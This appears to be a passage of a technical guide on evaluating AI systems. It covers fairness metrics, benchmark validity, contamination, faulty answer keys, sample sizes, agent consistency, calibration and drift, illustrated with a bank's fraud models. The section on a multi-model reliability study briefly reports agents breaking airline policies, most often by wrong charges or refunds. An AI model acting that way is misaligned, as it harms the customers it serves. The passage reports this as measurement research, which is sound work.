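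Bell and colleagues similarly favour comparing missed cases when a system offers help, such as tutoring for students at risk of failing. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify when predicting who will reoffend. The choice of measure is not purely statistical, and Bell and colleagues want evaluators to discuss it with the people the system will affect.

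The bank's plan compares false-alarm rates between groups, because a flag blocks an honest customer's payment. The bank should also compare recall, because a model that never flagged anyone in group Y would have a false-alarm rate of zero there but leave those customers with no protection from fraud. This means splitting the 1,000 frauds by group as well as the honest payments. The bank should record that it added this comparison after the plan was complete. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives another reason to report several measures, which is that a study that reports only one can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

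In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to equal error rates as a goal. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how well the model works. Suppose a bank knew the true risk of every payment, and each had either a 60% or a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Real fraud is much rarer, but these figures keep the sums simple. The bank flags the riskier payments, which make up 100 of every 1,000 in one group and 300 of every 1,000 in another. It would then flag 4.7% of legitimate payments in the first group and 16% in the second, although every risk estimate is right and the bank treats equally risky payments alike. To equalise these false-alarm rates, it would have to let through some of the riskier payments in the second group or flag some of the safer ones in the first.

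Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, even if accuracy requires using a protected characteristic. Women are usually less likely to turn violent later than men with similar criminal records, so a score that leaves out sex overstates the risk that women pose. Some places, including Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools for this reason.

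They also consider calibration a weak safeguard. A lender that scored applicants only by neighbourhood could have well-calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who lived in high-risk areas, much as lenders did through the illegal practice of redlining.

The case against equal error rates is persuasive when the risk estimates are sound, but the bank doesn't yet know whether B's are. Fraudsters may target group Y more often, or B may have been trained on too few of group Y's payments to distinguish unusual shopping from suspicious shopping. The bank could find out by comparing payments with the same score from B. If a smaller share of group Y's payments turned out to be fraudulent, B would be overstating that group's risk. The gap in false-alarm rates is therefore a reason to investigate B, but does not by itself show that B treats equally risky customers differently.

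Even this check relies on accurate labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate how likely Black defendants are to reoffend. The bank could have a similar problem if victims in group Y report fraud less often. The bank records an unreported fraud as an honest payment, so whenever B correctly flagged one, the test would count it as a false alarm.

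### Whether a metric measures what it claims to

If that happened, the false-alarm rate would partly measure how readily customers report fraud. A metric has construct validity, an idea from psychological testing, if it measures what it is meant to measure. A construct is something that can't be measured directly the way height can, such as intelligence or reasoning.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability should tend to agree. Discriminant validity means that those scores should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. If a maths benchmark agrees more with reading tests than with other maths tests, it may be measuring reading.

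Recall can be a poor measure of a fraud model even when every label is right, because it counts a €10 fraud and a €5,000 fraud equally. If a bank mainly wants to limit losses, the share of stolen money that the model stops is a more valid measure. A model that catches 85% of frauds might stop much less than 85% of the money.

Bias metrics can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes how Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

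Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that weak validity is common in tests of language models. They studied in detail 445 research papers that introduced new benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Searching titles and abstracts for mentions of benchmarks and language models reduced the pool to 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection.

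Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is often the case for "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These counts involve a lot of judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024.

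Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, beginning with a precise definition of what is being measured, and apply them to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They consider it a generally valid test of maths at that level, but are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of general logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could fail one by misreading the question or miscalculating. They therefore suggest measuring these skills separately.

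An evaluation can also miss group bias because its objective doesn't include testing for it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) raised this concern about AI 800-2, NIST's draft on testing language models. The Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups signed the letter on 31 March, asking NIST to recommend that evaluations in high-stakes fields test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a system gives different outputs for identical inputs because of a person's protected class, such as race. Disparate impact occurs when outcomes are unequal between such classes, even if the system treats identical inputs alike.

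An evaluator could test a housing assistant for disparate treatment by sending it requests that differ only in whether the buyer is described as Black or white. A separate test of outcomes is also useful, because the first test would not show whether the assistant steered people towards particular areas based on something correlated with race, such as their current postcode.

The groups also asked for results broken down by protected class, and for new benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending and employment. NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steered homebuyers by race. Its staff found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed, so they want human review alongside automated benchmarks. The letter does not specify how large a gap between demographic groups is acceptable or which measure should take priority when several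 conflict, so evaluators who followed it would still have to make and defend those choices.

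## Choosing the test data, and how much of it

The figures for models A and B come from the same 100,000 past payments. If those payments differ from the ones the bank will screen next year, or if a supplier trained its model on some of them, the figures could be precise and still mislead.

### What each kind of data can show

The most common test data are held-out data, which developers set aside from the same source as the training data. The bank has four other kinds to choose from.

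| Kind of data | The bank's version | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Payments from the same months as the training data | Whether the model learned general patterns or memorised examples | Conditions match those in training |
| New sites or later dates | Payments from a bank it has just bought, or from the months after training ended | How performance holds up under real distribution shift | Covers only the shifts that happened to occur |
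| Rare and edge cases | A customer's first purchase abroad, at 3 a.m., for ten times their usual amount | Performance on cases too scarce to affect an average | Gives no estimate of overall performance |
| Synthetic data | Invented payments that imitate a new fraud method | Performance on cases nobody has yet recorded | Depends on its makers' assumptions |
| Logs from real use | Payments that the current system screened last month | Performance on actual customers and volumes | The right answer is often missing |

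In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a well-known collection of naturally shifted data. In one of its ten datasets, Camelyon17, a classifier detects tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. The researchers trained a standard model on images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a hospital not used in training. Its accuracy was 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals but 70.3% at the new one. Someone relying on the first figure would have expected about 7 errors per 100 images at the new hospital, where there were about 30.

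Newer models may cope better, but the comparison is still worth copying. A fall like this can happen because the model handles the shift badly or because the new hospital's images are harder for any model. An evaluator can find out which by training a second model on data that includes some of the new hospital's images. If that model also does badly there, the images are probably harder.

Rare cases have to be collected on purpose. A kind of payment that occurs once in 10,000 would appear only about ten times in the bank's test data. The bank can gather more examples, but should report the results on them separately, because mixing them in would make the test harder than normal use.

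Synthetic data can supply cases that don't exist yet, but may be too tidy. If one template produced every synthetic fraud, a model that recognised the template would catch them all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends varied test items because quirks that the items share can distort a result. It also advises evaluators to match the style and complexity of real use. Test requests for an airline's agent should therefore include some that are vague, misspelt or missing a booking number. Artificially disturbed inputs, such as payments with missing fields, are also synthetic, but their purpose is stress testing.

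Logs are realistic but incomplete. When the bank's current system blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of the test data, the test omits the cases that looked most suspicious. If it labels them all as fraud, new models score better for repeating the old system's false alarms. The bank could instead let through a small random sample of suspicious low-value payments and record what happens, accepting that some will be fraudulent.

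### When the model has already seen the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Benchmarks on the public web are easily contaminated because language models learn from web pages. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark. It will score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and nobody could tell from the score alone that the extra nine points came from memorisation. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores, even if the model has never seen the questions.

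A fraud model can have a similar problem even without a public benchmark. Thieves often use a stolen card several times in an hour. If developers divide past payments at random, payments from the same theft will end up in both the training and test data, so the model can score well by recognising the card. It is safer to train on payments up to a certain date and test on cards that first appear after it.

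Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. NIST (2026) is trying this on a larger scale with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), whose road map it published on 24 July. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task. Developers submit models, which NIST tests on that data in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

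NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which give a model text and an image and require text in return. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 trials on recognising public-safety events.

The programme launched with results from a single model and will accept very few more tests and models in its first phase. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. AITE therefore can't help the bank choose between A and B, but the bank can copy the arrangement by hiding its test payments from both suppliers and running the models itself. If a supplier hosts its model, the bank reveals each test payment when it sends it for a score, so the contract should forbid the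 supplier to train on those payments.

Keeping the test data secret prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the test is reused. A developer who submits twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score has in effect tuned the model to the hidden test, without seeing any of its questions.

### When the answer key is wrong

Public benchmarks at least allow other researchers to find mistakes. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed by hand every task in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark whose grading errors made some agents look overconfident. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to give the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the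 policy would fail.

Other tasks left out information the agent needed. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", when the benchmark accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked enough detail. They put the effective ceiling on scores at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail ones. A score well above that ceiling would be suspicious, because the agent may have memorised the benchmark's wrong answers.

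They then corrected the keys, added the missing details and ran three models on both versions, averaging three runs for each.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first after the tasks were revised. On the original tasks, the three models were within six points of each other, a gap too small to mean much with only 50 tasks, so the errors had mostly hidden the differences between them. Some of the improvement may have come from easier tasks rather than fairer marking, because the new instructions gave the agents more information.

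Rabanser and colleagues instead removed the 24 faulty tasks from the 50 airline tasks, leaving 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* pages for the two sets each list 13 agents, with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8% on the full set and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks. Consistency across runs did not reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that is wrongly marked as failing a task on every run already counts as consistent.

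Removing tasks is quicker than correcting them, but it leaves a smaller test and may not remove every fault. If Cuadron and colleagues were right that 31 instructions lacked detail, excluding 24 tasks must have left at least seven of those instructions in the test, unless someone rewrote them.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has had problems with both contamination and faulty tests. Models repair faults in real software, and automated tests check each repair. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 138 make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed problems OpenAI found are about 16% of the total. OpenAI gave no error rate for the rest.

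Checking the cases that good models fail is an efficient way to find errors in a benchmark, but it doesn't show how common they are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, acknowledges that the error rate across the whole benchmark remains unknown, because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got no marks for. This kind of search can also favour the system that guided it, because it overlooks questions where the system and the answer key share a wrong answer.

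*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) uses a fairer design. The researchers sampled 100 examples from a benchmark for turning questions into database queries and corrected the errors they found. They then scored all 16 open-source agents from the benchmark's leaderboard on the original and corrected versions, to see how much the ranking depends on the errors. The bank could similarly take a random sample of payments, ask the customers whether they made them, and recalculate both models' results. It could also separately investigate payments labelled honest that both models flagged, where unreported fraud is most likely.

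### How many cases are enough

Even with perfect labels, a test score is an estimate from a sample. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen cases right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a system with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with a sample of 100 cases and 2.5 points with 1,000. If evaluators drew many such samples, the measured accuracy would fall within this margin of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A test of 1,000 cases can still be too small for comparing groups. If only 60 of the cases come from one group, the margin for that group is about 10 points.

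The bank's plan requires a model to catch at least 60% of fraud under stress, measured on 1,000 frauds. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a model that caught 615 could have a true rate of 58.5%. The bank could require 630, which would put the lower end of the range at about 60%. It should decide before testing whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of the range.

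The test has 99,000 honest payments, but the comparison of model A's false alarm rates between groups is still uncertain because group Y had only 30 false alarms. A standard approximation gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' rates a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/270), where 30 and 270 are the numbers of false alarms. On that basis, group Y's true rate could be anywhere from about 24% below group X's to about 62% above it. The bank's threshold of 0.8 allows the higher rate to exceed the lower by at most 25%, so model A may not meet it. Model B's failure is much more certain, because even at the low end of its range, its rate for group Y is 1.9 times its rate for group X.

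The usual formula gives a margin of zero when a test finds no failures, so that case needs a different one. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *f* of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 trials with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a critical fault occurs less than once in 10,000 payments, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without one.

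These calculations are most useful before testing. The International Network suggests using a power analysis to calculate how many cases a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. An evaluator who tests two systems on separate cases needs about 900 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy. Testing both systems on the same cases usually takes fewer, because an unusually hard case affects both.

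### Why repeating a task does not replace adding tasks

An evaluator who can't find 1,000 tasks might run 100 tasks ten times each, but the 1,000 results won't give the precision of 1,000 different tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise.

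If an evaluator runs *n* tasks *k* times each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

*B* is the variance in success rate between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks the second term but not the first.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the others. Its average success rate is 80%, *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.12.

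| Test | Results | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | 2.5 points |

With 100 tasks, the margin would never fall below 3.9 points, however many runs the evaluator added. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 results in the second row as independent would report a margin of 2.5 points when the real one was 4.5. If the agent failed exactly the same tasks on every run, *W* would be zero and repeated runs would not make the average more precise, but the evaluator would still need them to find out that the failures were consistent.

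The same applies to the rule for tests without failures. If an agent completes one refund correctly 300 times in a row, its failure rate on that refund is probably below 1%, but its failure rate on other refunds could be higher.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The margin of error an evaluator should report depends on which kind of accuracy they are claiming. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all possible questions similar to those in the benchmark.

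For the agent above, 100 tasks with ten runs each give a margin of 4.5 points for generalized accuracy but 2.1 points for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only those 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and *B* drops out. The narrower margin looks more impressive, but evaluators usually want to know about the wider population of tasks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

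Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal the AI model's ability plus the question's easiness. The method treats the questions as random draws from a larger population and estimates how widely their difficulty varies, so it can separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question.

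The method was applied to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a test of knowledge in several languages. Its accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but it gave narrower uncertainty ranges for generalized accuracy.

Separating the two kinds of variation also revealed a difference that could not be seen from accuracy alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the table problems varied less across repeated attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. A developer could therefore look for the particular table problems that cause trouble, but would gain less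 from doing the same with the logic problems.

The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' actual difficulty for the models. The bank should therefore be wary of relying on its staff's intuition alone to build a set of "hard" payments. Unusual difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions, which gives evaluators another way to decide which answers to check.

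The narrower ranges require more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but if the assumptions are wrong, the ranges may be too narrow. Generalized accuracy also does not cover every question a user might ask. The bank's plan excludes business accounts, so its results would not apply to them even with a better statistical method.

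## Measuring reliability across repeated runs and over time

Evaluators measure how much an agent's results vary between runs by repeating the same tasks under the same conditions. They also compare results from different dates to see whether a system is getting worse, which is harder because the world changes along with the system.

### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose an airline tests two agents on 100 tasks, runs each task many times, and finds that each agent succeeds in 80% of runs. The fixed agent solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run, independent of its other runs.

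Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. They average either figure over the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also use outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0.

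| | Fixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that two runs of a task disagree | 0% | 32% |

The last row follows from the one above it: subtract outcome consistency from 1 and halve the result.

The erratic agent scores almost perfectly on pass@5 and poorly on pass^5. The right metric depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run five attempts through automated tests and keep one that works. Pass^k suits a refund agent, because five customers with the same claim should all get the right answer. Either figure means little unless the evaluator states *k*, since the erratic agent's pass^k is 64% for two runs and 11% for ten.

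Outcome consistency should be reported with accuracy, since an agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent with an average success rate of *A* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*A* − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. An agent that improves from 80% to 95% will therefore look much more consistent even if its remaining failures are as random as before.

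### What a handful of runs can show

Evaluators estimate *p* from a few runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that solved every task half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying the shortfall from 1 by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of runs per task, corrects this bias. For the erratic agent, the shortfall rises from 0.51 to 0.64, which restores the score of 0.36.

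Pass^k has a similar problem. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives an estimate of 33% for pass^5. But only 56 of the 252 ways to choose five of those ten runs contain no failure, which gives 22%. Averaged over many tasks, the second method gives the right answer, while the first overestimates it.

Five runs are also too few to judge an agent's reliability on any single task. The erratic agent would succeed on all five runs for about 33 of the 100 tasks. An evaluator might list those 33 as safe to automate, although the agent fails each of them one time in five. Five successes in a row on a task establish, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 45%.

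The runs must also be true repeats. The evaluator has to restore the database between runs, or an agent that cancelled a booking on its first run will find nothing to cancel on its second. The settings should match those in real use, including the temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever the model allowed it and still saw results change. They attributed this to causes such as rounding differences in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

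### Scoring an agent's confidence

Erratic failures do less damage if the agent reports low confidence when it is about to fail, because someone can then check those cases. Evaluators usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

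Suppose an agent gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 150 right. Its accuracy is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. If it also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gap for that group is 5 points, and the overall error is (200 × 15 + 100 × 5)/300, or 11.7 points. Small groups can inflate this figure. If the agent had given only 20 answers with 90% confidence and got 15 right, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about 19 points, so the 15-point gap might be due to chance. Chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out because the calculation ignores their direction.

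Discrimination, which papers often call AUROC, measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. If three successes have scores of 90, 80 and 60, and two failures have scores of 70 and 50, the success has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so discrimination is 0.83. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

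The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate it with two agents that review code. One reports 70% confidence every time, while the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right in 70% of reviews, they score as follows.

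| | Always 70% | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 points | 12.5 points |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 |

The second agent is less well calibrated, since it is always right when it reports 95% confidence and always wrong when it reports 30%. It is still far more useful, because a team could accept every high-scoring result and check every low-scoring one without missing an error. Calibration matters more when the number itself is used in a calculation, such as a bank's estimate of expected losses.

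Accuracy also affects the Brier score. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.25 if that rate is 50% and 0.09 if it is 90%, though in both cases it cannot pick out its failures. Evaluators can compare agents of different accuracy fairly by measuring each agent's Brier score against the baseline for its success rate.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The version in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the two sets of values are not comparable. Princeton University's comment to NIST in March drew on the preprint, which covered 14 models.

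The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench left after the researchers removed those with known errors. The protocol repeats each task five times. The researchers also tested the agents on five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. In other runs they changed date formats and field names, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the logs for broken rules.

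On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's dashboard. With five runs per task, these scores mean that two runs of the same question disagreed 10% to 26% of the time on average. The most accurate model (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both scored 0.84. The less accurate model is consistent largely because it fails most tasks. No agent with its accuracy could score below 0.55. This weakens the researchers' claim that their metrics are independent of accuracy.

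The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the mix of actions scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on GAIA, and the order between 0.53 and 0.79. Time and spending also varied. The study's resource score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GAIA was 0.61, which implies that the standard deviation of its time and spending on a task was roughly half the mean. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, but they did not test that explanation.

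The study measures prompt sensitivity by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. One model that got 46.7% of the original questions right scored 0.69, so its accuracy fell to about 32% when the questions read like hurried messages. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers' explanation is that an airline task leaves few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question may start a different search and never recover.

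Injected faults did much less damage than changes of phrasing, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy despite the faults. Part of the reason may be that the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around each tool call retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before the agent sees any error. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, the agent saw errors on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

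Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, have improved most clearly in calibration. The study scores calibration as 1 minus the calibration error, and scores on GAIA ranged from 0.38 to 0.97. Discrimination scores on GAIA ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and have not improved noticeably, and the most accurate model scored lowest. Recent agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on open-ended questions they are not much better at identifying which of their answers are wrong.

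The most recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave these results out of their overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't hide a rare catastrophe.

GPT-5.5 is an example of how much one model's results can differ between benchmarks. The values come from the dashboard's GAIA table, Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and Princeton's *taubench airline* page. Higher values are better in every row.

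| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept under injected faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration (1 − error) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A company that wanted an agent for open-ended research would learn little from the right-hand column. Violations occurred in about 6% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The τ-bench figures may also rest on fewer runs than the protocol specifies, which would make outcome consistency look higher than it should. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks would give 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 comes to 79.5%. Three runs of each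 would give 78 results, and 62 successes out of 78 does come to 79.5%.

Across the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used two benchmarks with only one harness for each, and that another harness could give a different profile. They also note that the language model they used to judge rule violations makes errors, and that the choice of metrics and the way they combine into one score are partly subjective. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

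### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only in a perfect agent, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

The GAIA results mostly support the reply. A model with 30.8% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.73, while one with 33.2% had 0.58. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than a model that scored 54.7%, but less consistent, at 0.60 compared with 0.76. However, the four most accurate models all had a consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, as we would expect if the objection were right. Four models on one benchmark are limited evidence, and their discrimination scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, so accuracy clearly did not determine discrimination.

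Even a nearly perfect agent is likely to make mistakes when it handles many requests. If an agent gets a common request right 99% of the time and its failures are random, it has only a 37% chance of handling 100 such requests without a mistake.

### When the inputs change, and when their meaning does

The bank's fraud classifiers need little of this repetition. Scoring a few thousand payments twice is enough to confirm that a model's scores don't change between runs. But the bank still needs to know whether the model works as well in one month as in another.

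Monthly figures can move several percentage points by chance. If the 1,000 frauds in the bank's test data were spread evenly over ten months, each month would have 100. Model B catches 85% of fraud overall, and the margin of error on 100 frauds is about 7 percentage points, so a month at 79% would not show that anything had changed. Over ten months, the chance that at least one figure falls outside its margin by luck is roughly 40%. The bank should allow for both the margin of error and the number of months when it decides how large a fall will trigger a retest.

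After deployment there is a further difficulty, which is that the right answers arrive late. A customer may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks. The bank can, however, check at once whether the payments themselves have changed, and a common tool for this is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts payments into bands, for example by size, and compares each band's share of payments with its share in the test data:

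PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

Suppose 50% of payments used to be small, 30% medium and 20% large, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The small band contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, to the population stability index (PSI). The medium band contributes nothing, and the large band contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

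The rule of thumb does not account for sample size. With 100 payments in each sample, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.04 on average, so 0.063 would be unremarkable. With 100,000 in each, 0.063 would certainly reflect a real change, though perhaps a harmless one, such as people making larger purchases before a holiday. The index also measures only one variable at a time, so it would miss a sharp rise in large payments at night if the overall shares of large payments and of night payments stayed the same.

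A more serious gap is that the PSI doesn't measure outcomes. If fraudsters move from large payments to small ones, where model B is weakest, the PSI won't change as long as the mix of payments stays at 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Payment size | Payments, before and after | Frauds before | Frauds after | Share of fraud B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50,000 | 100 | 700 | 50% |
| Medium | 30,000 | 200 | 200 | 85% |
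| Large | 20,000 | 700 | 100 | 90% |

The PSI is zero because every band has the same number of payments as before, yet B's recall has fallen from 85% to 61%. A small payment is now seven times as likely to be fraudulent, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes that statisticians call concept drift.

Only fresh outcomes can reveal the fraudsters' move. Staff reviews of flagged payments give the bank an early estimate of precision, but not of the fraud that B misses. The bank needs customer reports, or prompt checks on a random sample of the payments that B let through, to estimate that. The signs of drift listed by Pan and colleagues include falling performance while the inputs hold steady, and errors on sentinel cases, which are a fixed set that the operator reruns at intervals. Sentinel cases work well when a supplier may have altered a hosted model without notice, because any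 change in the results must come from the system. They would miss the fraudsters' move because old payments with old labels don't reflect it.

Pan and colleagues point out that how sensitive the alarms should be depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a late one. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would send the bank looking for a nonexistent problem about 18 times a year.

### Why failure counts need a denominator

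Failure records from a system in use can also show whether it is improving. Pan and colleagues analysed Californian reports from four companies over two years, which recorded 479 disengagements, or cases in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode.

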